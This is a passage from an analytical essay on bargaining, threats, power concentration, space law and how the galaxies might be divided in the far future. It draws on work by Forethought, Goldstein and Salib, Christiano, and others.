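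Alice also has to believe that Bob has the new goal. People usually learn what others value by watching what they do, but Bob doesn't want to spend resources on his surrogate goal when nobody is threatening him, so his behavior gives Alice less reason to believe he has it. Once he really has the goal, he also has a reason to hide it or to protect it with another surrogate. Baumann thinks that AI systems might avoid some of these problems if their designers included the surrogate from the start and others could inspect the systems' goals.

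In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could behave this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, such as spending $100 on advertisements against someone's business, and an equally costly threat to burn the money. They wanted the model to give in to both equally often. Simply telling the model to do this worked much worse than training it on examples or using a three-step procedure. In that procedure, the model first checks whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money. If so, it rewrites the scenario with the ordinary threat, then responds to the new version without seeing the original. The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

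The experiment shows that designers can build the required response into an AI system, at least in short written scenarios where the only choice is whether to give in. It didn't test whether real threateners would believe the surrogate goal was real and change their threats.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how people bargain that leaves everyone at least as well off however they would have bargained otherwise. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the idea with two countries that want the same desert. Each appoints a representative, who can demand the desert or give way. If both representatives send armies to demand it, the resulting war is worth −3 to each country. If only one demands it, that representative's country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both give way,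 each country gets 1.

The countries could instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3. The representatives then have the same incentives, so they should make the same demands as before. But when both demand the desert, no war follows, and each country actually gets 1.

In the only equilibrium where both countries behave alike, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, and they fight one time in 16. Replacing war with the harmless clash raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries only have to make the new instructions conditional on each other, so that neither can send an army against an unarmed neighbour. They don't have to agree on who deserves the desert or know that their representatives would play this equilibrium.

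*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends the idea to more situations by letting players pay each other, destroy some of their own gains, or sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on how the bargaining ends. When players can sell such contracts, safe improvements exist in essentially every game except those where the players' total payoff is the same in every outcome. In randomly generated games, the new methods found improvements more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger, especially when players could pay each other.

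Even if an improvement exists, some parties may not adopt it. If Alice expects a failed bargain to do little damage, she may demand more. Bob may then refuse to take part unless he can verify that his participation hasn't raised her demands. They may also prefer different improvements and fail to agree on one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies agents who commit to renegotiate whenever their demands clash. Under certain assumptions about what they believe, each agent prefers to take part, and none ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special effort, but worries that hasty early commitments could rule them out.

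These methods don't change either side's bargaining power, even if everyone adopts them. That makes them easier for threateners to accept, but Alice can still extort as much as she could before.

### Banning threats

Only a reliable ban on threats would both prevent the harm and let Bob keep his galaxies. Threats destroy value overall, so people who don't know whether they will make or receive them should want a ban. But Forethought doubts that a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be both acceptable to everyone and stable.

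The main difficulty with a ban is that some people expect to gain from threats. In the example with private information, Alice expects to gain 40 galaxies by threatening Bob. If Bob doesn't yet know how much he will mind the harm, he expects to lose 60, because half the time he would pay 90 and half the time he would suffer harm as bad to him as losing 30. Both would prefer a ban if he paid her 50 galaxies to accept it. But she would then have profited from her power to threaten, which would give other people a reason to acquire the same power.

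The deal also becomes harder to reach once Bob knows more. If he learns that he would mind the harm only as much as losing 30 galaxies, he won't give up more than 30 for a ban, but Alice wants at least 40. People are therefore more likely to agree on a ban early, before they know who could threaten whom and how much each would suffer.

A court would also have to decide what counts as a threat. Alice could say that she had always planned to mistreat the animals and was offering to stop, as Paul does with meat. To prove otherwise, Bob would have to show what she would have done if he didn't exist. A law against harmful acts would avoid that question, but people find very different things terrible. If the law forbade whatever anyone found terrible enough, a group could stop its neighbours from living in a harmless way just by coming to hate it.

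## Check who holds power at the start and what the rules forbid

A court would need police to stop Alice's threats, and someone would have to decide who the police obey. Whoever controls the government when people divide up space can also decide who gets which galaxies, what owners may do with them and whether they may sell them. We have taken all of this as given in working out trades so far.

### When few people hold power

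Forethought warns that if only a few people have power, it is less likely that any of them will bargain for the correct moral view. Suppose one person in 100 holds some value system. If ten people chosen at random shared all power, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one of them held that value system. With 1,000 people, it would be almost certain.

The group's expected share of power is 1% whether power is spread out or concentrated, so concentration hurts it mainly by removing the chance to trade. In the example of a thousand galaxies, a minority that owned 1% of everything got half of what it ideally wanted under Nash bargaining. If a lottery made one person dictator instead, the minority would have a 1% chance of getting everything, which is worth only a fiftieth as much to it. But if nobody would trade with the minority, owning 1% of space would be worth the same to it as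 a 1% chance of owning all of it.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) predicts that people who seize power will be more likely than a randomly chosen person to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. As dictators, they would also never have to listen to anyone who disagreed with them.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) describes two ways advanced AI could concentrate power. A leader could make military and police AI systems loyal only to him, perhaps secretly. Or a country or company could, without violence, outgrow all the others combined by being the first to claim most of the sun's energy output, which is roughly a billion times what reaches the Earth.

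### What a majority can forbid

Spreading power widely doesn't protect a minority if the majority can ban whatever it likes. Forethought points out that a majority could forbid goods that it has little interest in but that a minority values highly. MacAskill compares this to drug prohibition. Most people don't much want MDMA or psychedelics, but a minority values them highly, and they arguably do little harm to society. Most rich countries still make it a crime to distribute them.

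Suppose 99 people would each pay $1 to ban something, and one person would pay $1,000 to keep it. In a vote, the ban passes 99 to one, although the opponent loses about ten times as much as the others gain in total. If he could buy an exemption for $200, shared equally among the others, everyone would be better off than under the ban. But the law would have to allow such exemptions, which drug laws don't. Many people would also refuse the deal on principle, just as some of Pelc's respondents objected to making deals over beliefs.

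A ban like this could deprive the total utilitarians of nearly everything they value. If most voters found enormous numbers of simulated minds distasteful, they could forbid them everywhere. The minority might still own 999 galaxies but could no longer use them to run those minds.

Some bans are worth having, though. Few people would want owners to be free to create beings that suffer terribly, and threats and locust values may also need limits. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, defend markets and democratic government as the best institutions for the far future. They expect individual rights to protect minorities and elected assemblies to let groups compromise. This is a reasonable hope, but most countries that ban psychedelics have both individual rights and elected assemblies. Rights protect the freedoms people thought of when they wrote them down, so they are unlikely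 to cover something hardly anyone wants today.

The voting method matters too. Under plurality rule, each voter names one candidate and can't say how much they like the others. In *How to Make the Future Better*, Forethought prefers methods such as approval voting, where people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Forethought adds that voting rules are very hard to change, because changing them shifts the balance of power. A poor method adopted early could therefore last a long time.

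### Early decisions that could last

Empires and fortunes have usually broken up in the end. Rulers die, their successors want something else, and rebels or foreign armies intervene. Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove these sources of change. A government could train an AI to enforce its constitution, keep copies in many places, and use the original to check that later versions still had the same aims. It would be as if the US Supreme Court could ask James Madison what he meant by a clause in the Constitution. Rulers might also live indefinitely, or design a next generation that agreed with them.

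They wouldn't need all these powers at the start. A government that could secure itself for ten years might use that time to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure the next 40. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it leads to permanent rule depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. Suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first stage. If that chance halves at every stage, it has an 81% chance of never losing power. If the chance stays at 10% per stage, it has only a 12% chance of lasting 20 stages and no chance of lasting forever. But 20 stages would take about 10 million years, so a government that eventually lost power could still decide who gets the galaxies.

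Goldstein and Salib think such arguments neglect politics. They note that the main study of the subject, *AGI and Lock-in*, assumes a single institution with unchallenged military and economic power, and no such institution has ever existed. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights are meant to prevent one from forming. It also isn't clear why people who share power would agree to give it up.

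This is a good objection to the idea that a world government will probably lock in its values, but it is weaker against another possibility that Forethought raises. If star systems are easy to defend, thousands of separate owners could each keep what they first received, without any of them dominating the rest. Space would then stay roughly as people first divided it, except for what the owners sold or gave away.

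### Why the date of a bargain matters

People may sell their claims to space cheaply while they are still poor. For example, suppose Ruth and Tom have to divide 100 galaxies. Tom wants only galaxies and values each at 1. Ruth also values each galaxy at 1, but she is poor and values a comfortable life at 90. Economists call preferences like hers quasilinear because she can soon satisfy some of her wants, but her desire for galaxies is linear. A comfortable life takes almost no resources compared with those in a galaxy. Without a deal, neither of them gets anything.

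If Ruth gets a comfortable life and *g* galaxies, Nash bargaining maximises (90 + *g*)(100 − *g*), so she gets 5 galaxies and Tom gets 95. If they wait until Ruth is rich, she already has a comfortable life and gains only galaxies from a deal. Nash bargaining then maximises *g*(100 − *g*), so they get 50 each.

The early deal is so good for Tom only because Ruth can't count on getting rich without it. If she thinks she has an even chance of getting rich anyway, she gets 27.5 galaxies. If she is certain of it and willing to wait, she gets 50, however poor she is today. People who expect AI to make everyone rich soon may therefore be less willing to sell their claims to space than you would expect from how poor they are now.

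A deal that favours Tom also has to last. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Forethought says this helped persuade countries other than the US to join.

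Expiry dates make mistakes easier to correct, but they also let people renegotiate. If Ruth and Tom's agreement ends after she becomes rich, she'll ask for 50 galaxies. One compromise is to make the shares permanent but let the rules about their use expire. This could keep the gains from an early bargain and let people correct mistakes in the rules, but not mistakes in the shares.

### Four rules for dividing unclaimed space

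Governments could divide the galaxies in several ways, and each favours different values.

| Rule | Whose values it favours | Can resale correct a bad start? |
|---|---|---|
| First claim | The fastest and least cautious | Only if the winners want something the losers have |
| Equal shares, then trade | Large groups, and small groups that want what others will sell cheaply | Often, because everyone starts with something to sell |
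| Auction | The rich, especially those with linear values | Partly, because poor bidders have little to offer later either |
| Majority vote | The majority, even if it cares only slightly | Only if the majority allows sales |

According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, it is reasonably likely that whoever claims resources first will in practice keep them, a rule it calls "seizers keepers". The race to claim them could be short, since Forethought estimates that launching small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every other reachable galaxy would probably take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output.

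Giving space to whoever claims it first rewards haste. Suppose two companies can each launch probes now, with a 50% chance that the probes will keep their founders' values, or in ten years, with a 90% chance. Probes that lose those values still occupy the space they reach. If both companies wait, each gets half of space and can expect 45% of the total to be used as it wishes. If only one launches now, it gets all of space and can expect 50%, leaving nothing for the other. So both launch now, and each can expect only 25%.

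Unlike equal shares, an auction gives richer people more influence. In the example of the thousand galaxies, suppose the minority is 1% of the population but has only 0.1% of the wealth. With equal shares and a competitive market, it gets all 999 distant galaxies. If everyone instead spends all their wealth at an auction, the minority gets only about 100, because the majority can afford to buy the other 899 even though it values them only slightly. If there are also a few collectors who have 10% of the wealth and want every galaxy for themselves, the minority gets only about ten. With equal shares, it would still get about 989 if the collectors were one person in 10,000. A government could combine the two rules by giving everyone the same number of tokens to bid with.

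Dividing space equally requires deciding who gets a share. Forethought leaves open whether future generations, past generations and digital people should get one. If digital people count and can copy themselves, whoever does so fastest gets the most space. In a world of 10 billion people, someone who made 90 billion copies of himself before the deadline would receive 90% of space and win every vote.

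Goldstein and Salib object to equal shares for a different reason. When many people own tiny pieces of something, anyone who wants to use it has to bargain with all of them, and each can hold out for a better price. If everyone owns it in common instead, nobody has much reason to put it to good use. Goldstein and Salib prefer clear, medium-sized property rights, even if people get them by arriving first. Their objection to tiny pieces would apply to a galaxy split among billions of owners, but it has less force if people receive shares in a fund that sells whole galaxies and divides the money.

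### Whether resale corrects a bad start

Goldstein and Salib worry less about who gets space first, because trade moves resources to their "highest-value users" no matter who held them before. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor US Steel dominates world markets today. An owner who hoards a resource also gives inventors a reason to find a substitute.

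Standard Oil is a weak comparison for ownership of galaxies. A government broke up the company, as Goldstein and Salib acknowledge. Nobody can invent a substitute for matter and energy in general, as they can for oil. And the highest-value user still has to pay. If a company claims all 1,000 galaxies and has a linear use for every one, people who own no space probably won't be able to buy any.

Goldstein and Salib reply that owners with linear values can still gain from trade by specialising. One civilisation might study propulsion while another works on turning matter into computers. Both would get more from their resources and, by expanding sooner, lose fewer of the galaxies that cosmic expansion carries out of reach every year. But these gains needn't change anyone's share. If new technology doubles what every galaxy can produce, the owner of 990 galaxies still has 99 times as much as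 the owner of ten.

Goldstein and Salib also cite work on a "Coasean singularity", in which bargaining costs almost nothing and the main remaining question is who starts with what. On that view, better bargaining makes the initial division of resources more important, because it removes the other reasons a person might end up with less than she could have.

### What space law says now

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to take any part of outer space as national territory, whether by claiming sovereignty, using it or occupying it. In September 2026, President Trump posted a photo of the Moon with the words "The Moon is Ours". *Trump claims the US owns the moon* (Milovanovic, 2026) describes the post as a violation of the treaty. The post doesn't give the US ownership of the Moon, but if the US made a formal claim, the treaty provides no court to rule on it and no police to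 enforce the ban, as *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (Space Daily, 2026) points out.

The treaty is less clear about whether people can own what they extract. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed laws that let companies do so, on the idea that a miner can own ore without owning the Moon, much as a fishing crew owns its catch but not the sea. Russia has criticised these laws. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel proposes new law requiring permits for space exploration* reports on an Israeli bill that would require permits for satellite launches and asteroid mining.

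A United Nations working group is trying to agree on principles for using space resources. The draft by Freeland and Ahmed (2025), *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, repeats the ban on national appropriation. It marks as not yet agreed a clause stating that extraction isn't in itself appropriation. Countries still had no common understanding on that clause in October 2025, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025). Other open questions in the July 2025 draft included how to share the benefits, how to transfer ownership, and whether an international body should license mining.

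The United Nations transcript *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* records that in April 2026 the group planned up to six more meetings and aimed for consensus by 2027. Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, explains that a new draft in September selected, combined or removed earlier alternatives. Countries can still change the draft, and its principles won't be binding. The Artemis Accords, which set out practical expectations for lunar missions and have 70 signatories, aren't binding either, and Space Daily notes that they don't amend the treaty.

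The law could reward first arrivals without letting them own anything. One clause still in dispute in July 2025 would allow a country to declare a temporary safety zone around its mining site. The US and China are competing to build bases near the lunar south pole, according to International Business Times' *Who Owns the Moon?* (2026). If one of them declared a zone around the best site and kept renewing it, it would control the site in practice. Open Lunar Foundation's *The Moon* warns that whoever arrives first could set the rules for everyone else, and proposes agreeing on those rules beforehand.

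The distinction between owning a place and owning what is taken from it works for a few tonnes of ore, but it would mean little for a star if someone used all its energy and matter. Under another disputed clause in Freeland and Ahmed's draft, countries should avoid destroying celestial bodies or using up an area's resources. If people applied that rule to other star systems, it would favour those who want space left alone over those who want to take planets apart for materials.

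### Proposals to delay the division

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests several ways to postpone the division of space until people have thought about it more. Countries could ban some uses of space resources or require international approval for them. These limits could take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of the Earth's. A new treaty could also bar anyone from leaving the solar system or claiming anything outside it without international agreement, perhaps with an exception for science. Forethought thinks this might meet little resistance today, because few officials believe it will matter soon. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that treaties on space resources could expire unless countries renewed them.

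Goldstein and Salib are suspicious of long delays. At 3% growth a year, an economy becomes more than 350 times larger in 200 years, so a society that spent 200 years reflecting before any radical change would have to hold growth back. They doubt a free society could do this.

Their argument works better against a pause in all development than against a ban on leaving the solar system. If people already used as much energy as reaches the Earth from the sun, and their use grew by 3% a year, they would need about 700 years to use the sun's whole output. The ban wouldn't restrict their energy supply until then. But if advanced AI made energy use double every year, they would reach that limit, and feel pressure to break the ban, in about 30 years.

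### Sharing power and still being able to govern

Somebody has to enforce whatever rules people choose, and goods that everyone values a little may need tax funding. But a government strong enough to tax and police every star system could also seize them all.

Goldstein and Salib use a theory from political science to argue that a strong government is safer if its leaders need many people's support. Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend on staying in power. She can divide it among her essential supporters or buy a public good worth $100 to every citizen. If she needs 1,000 supporters, she can give each of them $1 million. If she needs 50 million, she can give them only $20 each, so they prefer the public good. Voting rights can also make promises believable. When a revolt threatens, the rich may offer to share their wealth, but the poor will expect them to stop once the danger passes.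 A lasting right to vote on taxes makes the offer more credible.

Voters might not keep this power. Forethought fears that even democracies could become autocratic once governments no longer need people to work or fight. Goldstein and Salib answer that a government funded by taxes on AI would still depend on the citizens who owned the AI. If one company owned it all, voters could have the government take the company over. Both replies assume that the police and army would still obey an elected government, but a leader with personally loyal AI soldiers could ignore the vote. Forethought's suggestions for preventing this include buying military AI from several suppliers, having more than one branch of government oversee it, and requiring AI systems to refuse to help with coups.

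Whoever is ahead would also need a reason to share power. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* argues that the US would do much better with 80% of a very large pie than with an 80% chance of all of it. That is true for people whose values have diminishing returns to resources. Someone with linear values would consider the two equally good, so the argument is weakest for the leaders who most want the galaxies.

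Some people might prefer to give power to a few good people. In an example from Goldstein and Salib, a well-meaning group has a 20% chance of seizing power and creating a future half as good as the best possible one, while a free society would certainly create one 45% as good. The group's plan is worth only 10% in expectation, and it would need a 90% chance of success to match the free society. But these numbers are invented, and someone who expected a free society to achieve only 5% would favor the group's plan, at least if the worst result of a failed attempt were a worthless future. The result could be much worse than that if a failed attempt put a cruel dictator in charge.

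Goldstein and Salib imagine many levels of government, with fewer requirements at the wider levels. Planets would mostly govern themselves, and large regions of space would agree only on the basic rules needed for peaceful relations. This would limit the damage a bad government at the top could do, but it would also limit what people could pay for together. In the earlier model, more than 5 billion people must pay jointly for consensium, so nobody would buy it if each planet had a billion people and taxed only itself.

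## Judge how good an efficient allocation would be

Suppose power stays widely shared, nobody carries out threats, and people make every deal that would benefit all the parties. The resulting allocation is efficient, but that only means the owners can't do better by trading with each other. How good it is depends on what they do with their galaxies.

As mentioned earlier, Christiano guessed that successful bargaining would lead to a future about 10 times worse by his own values, and probably not 1,000 times worse. He also guessed that altruists with only 1% of resources would create most of the value.

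### How much of the value altruists would create

Suppose altruists hold a share *s* of all resources and, by their own standards, produce *e* times as much value per unit as other owners do. Their part of all value is

*se*/(*se* + 1 − *s*)

We can also compare the future with one in which altruists own everything. It achieves this fraction of that value:

*s* + (1 − *s*)/*e*

The table assumes that altruists hold 1% of resources.

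| Altruists' value per unit, relative to other owners (*e*) | Altruists' part of all value | Fraction of possible value achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% |
| 10 | 9% | 11% |
| 100 | 50% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 1.1% |

Christiano's second guess is therefore right if altruists use resources at least 100 times as well as everyone else. But this would be bad news, because altruists would account for most of the value only if the other 99% of resources produced very little.

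His two guesses are inconsistent if altruists hold only 1% of resources. With that share, a future 10 times worse than it could be implies that *e* is about 11, so altruists create only a tenth of the value. To create more than half the value of such a future, they would need more than 5% of resources. Christiano expected patience to increase altruists' share, so he could consistently believe both guesses.

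Trade could also increase the altruists' share. In the thousand-galaxy example, Nash bargaining took the minority from ten galaxies to about 504. If the minority are the altruists, the future then achieves at least half its possible value, even if the majority's galaxies are worth nothing to the altruists, provided those galaxies do no harm. If *e* is large, the future's value depends almost entirely on how much the altruists own after trading.

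### How much value other owners would create

There are good reasons to think *e* could be large. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, point out that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Only part of that energy supports conscious experience, and only part of that supports the best experiences. Minds designed to have good experiences might get orders of magnitude more from the same energy.

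Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that a few uses of resources are far better than the rest. In support, it cites a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about how much better some uses of a galaxy are than others. A better reason to accept the claim is that people could arrange a galaxy's matter in an enormous number of ways, so an owner with some aim other than doing the most good would be unlikely to choose one of the best.

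On the other hand, people often do good without aiming at it. Hardly anyone has tried to make the whole world rich, but people pursuing their own interests have made it far richer. Forethought accepts that self-interest could make the future vastly better than the present. It doubts that self-interest could get close to the best possible future, partly for Christiano's reason that selfish people wouldn't create enough happy lives. They might also create servants whose lives are bad. And the best experiences might be possible only for minds very unlike ours. A selfish person would have no reason to create such a mind if she couldn't become one and still be herself.

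Self-interest would work better if wellbeing were all that mattered and anyone who had a good experience tended to recognise it as good. Selfish people might then all discover the same excellent experiences. Forethought thinks that these views have some merit but that nobody should be confident in them.

Other owners might produce good things as a means to something else. Nearly any large project requires knowledge and engineering, and if these are valuable in themselves, every owner will create some value. But owners who want these things only as a means will probably produce much less of them than owners who value them for themselves, just as someone who only wants to be well read will own far fewer books than someone who loves owning them. So *e* is probably not infinite, but it could easily be in the hundreds or thousands.

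### Whether the good would outweigh the harm

The formula assumes that other owners do no harm on balance. If each unit of resources they own instead does *d* times as much harm as the good an altruist would do with it, the value of the future is *s* − (1 − *s*)*d*. If altruists hold 1% of resources, the future is worse than nothing whenever *d* is more than about 0.01.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the good will probably outweigh the harm. They compare what future people will want for the world with what we would want after careful reflection. Future people's aims could be parallel to ours (they want the same things), orthogonal (they want things we don't care about) or anti-parallel (they want exactly what we think is bad). There are so many possible aims that people who disagree with us will probably have orthogonal aims rather than anti-parallel ones. For example, an AI that wants to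 make paperclips isn't opposed to people being happy.

If so, people will devote far more resources to deliberately creating happiness than to deliberately creating suffering. Most resources may still go to orthogonal aims, and pursuing those could cause suffering by accident. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect deliberate efforts to produce much more happiness or suffering per unit of resources than accidents do, so the happiness created by even a small group of altruists could outweigh the suffering that many others cause by accident. Christiano's reasoning about the 1% is similar. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that human survival is good in expectation on most moral views concerned with wellbeing. This can hold even if most futures are not good, as long as the good ones contain more value than the bad ones contain harm.

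One objection in DiGiovanni's long critique of this argument is that happiness may be harder to create than suffering. Many people think a really good life needs freedom, love, knowledge and much else all at once, while pain alone is enough to make a life terrible. DiGiovanni cites the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who thinks a world of intense but mindless pleasure would not be very good, while a world of intense pain would be very bad. If that is right, careless owners could do a lot of harm while creating little value, and even altruists might need a lot of resources to create value.

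DiGiovanni also questions whether any amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. Total utilitarians have to accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion. They must hold that a world of very happy people who never suffer is worse than one with a much larger number of people in agony, as long as the second world also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Someone who rejects this may think that a future with astronomical numbers of miserable people is bad no matter how many happy people it contains.

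Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess there is a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings or things we would care about on reflection, including some that people could help. If it does, altruists might use a quarter of their resources to reduce existing harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also guess that altruists will use 40 times as many resources as people who want to cause harm. On these guesses, about 5% of the two groups' combined resources would, in expectation, reduce existing harm and 2.5% would create new harm, so even someone who cares only about preventing harm should want humanity to survive.

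DiGiovanni accepts the other guesses for the sake of argument but thinks the ratio should be at most 10 to one, because many people who think of themselves as altruists will want to spread life, including lives full of suffering. About 4.5% would then reduce existing harm and 10% would create new harm. The answer changes at a ratio of about 20 to one, and neither side has data to show whether the future ratio will be above or below that. DiGiovanni doesn't think anyone should try to cause extinction, and suggests that people with different moral views work together to improve the future instead.

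### Results for different moral views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly-great" if it achieves more than half the value of the best feasible one. The table gives their conclusions about whether trade would lead to such a future, depending on which moral view is correct.

| Correct moral view | If a small but meaningful share of resources goes to executed threats | If nobody carries out threats |
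|---|---|---|
| Bounded, subtracts bad from good before applying the limit, and gives them similar weight | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded, subtracts bad from good before applying the limit, and gives bad much more weight | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded, with good and bad counted separately | Unlikely, and the future may be worth nothing or less | Likely |
| Linear, with similar weight for good and bad | Unlikely unless one use of resources nearly satisfies several views | Unlikely unless one use of resources nearly satisfies several views |
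| Linear, with much more weight for bad | Unlikely | Unlikely |

If there are no threats, bounded views do well because satisfying them takes few resources. Forethought recommends ensuring that people with these views get the small share they need, since this would take very little from everyone else.

The third row looks too optimistic about a future without threats. On a view that counts good and bad separately, one star full of suffering among 10^22 good ones was enough to bring the total below half. People would therefore have to prevent nearly all cruelty and neglect as well as threats. They might manage this through trade, but it would be very difficult.

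Only the view in the first row gives a good outcome even with threats, and that view has a strange implication. Suppose a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancel out the happiness everywhere else, so that the future is no better than extinction. Adding one flourishing society around a single star would then make the future mostly-great.

People who aren't sure which view is right can't simply average the results. Suppose one linear view and two bounded views seem equally likely to be correct. A happy society that never leaves the solar system achieves 0.01% of the best feasible value on the linear view and 80% on each bounded view, so the average is about 53%. But this assumes that the best feasible future is equally valuable on all three views. If the happy society is equally valuable on all three instead, the best feasible future is 10,000 times better than that society on the linear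 view and only 1.25 times better on each bounded view. The happy society then achieves about 0.03% of the average value of the best future.

Forethought argues against the first method. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using the first method would have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its previous weight, just because there was more space to use. Forethought tentatively concludes that linear views should count for more when all the options are better than extinction. This makes an allocation that does well only on bounded views less satisfactory.

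### How much of its potential the future might achieve

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill wrote that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised this to nearly 10% because of the arguments about moral agreement and trade. After studying them more closely, he lowered it slightly, to 5–10%.

He uses such estimates to compare priorities. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would then achieve 10% of the possible value, preventing every catastrophe would add an expected 2% of the possible value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72%.

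MacAskill's 5–10% is similar to Christiano's factor of 10, but the two figures measure different things. Christiano's applies if people bargain successfully, while MacAskill's includes futures in which they never get the chance. MacAskill's is also an average, so 7% could mean a 7% chance of the best feasible future, with nothing of value otherwise, or the certainty of a future 7% as good as the best.

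The estimate is a judgement, but a toy model in *No Easy Eutopia* gives a similar figure. The model treats the value of the future as the product of five independent factors, such as freedom and happiness, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than 99.9% of possible futures is worth 0.48, so the average is between 6% and 7% of that.

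*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that there could be hundreds of factors, and that the average future might achieve only 10^−20 of the value of a near-best one. But Forethought defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile. With 100 factors of this kind, the median future achieves less than a hundred-trillionth of that value. The average is still about a tenth of it, because a few extremely good futures raise the average. So the objection is more convincing about what will probably happen than about expected value.

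A future can achieve a low percentage of the value that is possible without being bleak. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that even our own world without any of its pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of that value.

### Beings who own nothing

Animals, future people and minds without property affect the allocation only if some owner cares about them. Suppose a company runs simulated workers who suffer, and could make them content by giving up 1% of its output. If other people would together pay the company the equivalent of 2% to do this, they can make a deal. If they would pay only 0.5%, the workers go on suffering and the allocation is still efficient among the owners. Even if the suffering were a thousand times worse, the outcome would be the same unless someone became willing to pay more.

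Brauner and Grosse-Holz are fairly hopeful about such workers. They think owners could avoid most of the suffering and keep most of the productivity, so even a little concern for the workers would prevent much of the suffering. But DiGiovanni points to factory farming, where people treat animals badly for fairly small benefits. Humans slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, although many people say they care about animal welfare.

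Forethought adds that past moral progress often came from people who protested, went on strike and argued for their own rights. Chickens can't do this, and people could design digital minds that never complain. Giving such minds property would help those that want something better. But a mind designed to enjoy serving its owner might use its money to serve him more, even if its servitude is bad.

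Future people raise a further problem, because today's decisions affect who will exist. If an owner leaves a galaxy empty, nobody lives there who could be worse off, but a total utilitarian would still see an enormous loss. In Forethought's example, more than a billion people would live in the US now if women there had continued to have at least four children on average. The people who were never born could not object to smaller families.

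People might also change their own desires, or their children's, so that they were satisfied with very little. If everyone came to want only a small garden, giving everyone a garden would be efficient, even if they could have had something far better.

### Whose standards to use

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. On their view, an efficient allocation can serve owners' aims very well even when those aims are wrong. If no owner wants what really matters, trade will produce it only by accident, if at all.

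Even if there is a correct moral view and people could discover it, they might not act on it. Forethought expects such a view to seem strange to most people. If believing a moral claim automatically motivates people to act on it, they may prefer not to find out whether it is true, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. If it doesn't, they may accept the claim without changing what they do.

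Subjectivists think that what is good depends on what a person wants, or would want after ideal reflection, so they can't say that an allocation serves the wrong aims by a standard independent of everyone's preferences. But people will still judge the same allocation very differently. In the thousand-galaxies example, the outcome without trade was worth 0.99 to the majority and 0.01 to the minority. A subjectivist in the minority has as much reason to be disappointed as a realist would, even though the subjectivist has no reason to think the majority has made a mistake.

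Forethought doubts that everyone would want the same things after enough reflection. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians would need to agree on what pleasure is and which kinds of mind produce the most of it. Forethought compares reflection to a random walk in which everyone starts from the same place. The expected distance between two walkers grows with the square root of time, so if they walk for a million times as long, they should end up about a thousand times further apart.

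Some subjectivists reply that after reflection they would also want other people to get what they want. An efficient allocation would then look much better to them, because they would value the majority's success as well as their own. Forethought compares this expectation to a six-year-old's certainty that she and a classmate will be best friends forever. After reflecting for a very long time, people may have little in common with each other or with who they are now.

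Someone who expects no agreement might conclude that she should seek power for herself. Forethought considers a person with a billionth of all power. The future she is heading for is worth a hundred-millionth as much to her as one in which she had all the power. Becoming 100 times more powerful would raise this to a millionth. If people's values converge, the future is worth far more to her, perhaps 10% of its potential. Increasing humanity's chance of survival by one in 100,000 would then achieve about as much as seeking power. Forethought thinks a lifetime of work could do better than that, so it recommends acting mostly as if values will converge. But if she thought the chance of convergence was only one in a thousand, her work would have to achieve about a thousand times as much to be the better choice.
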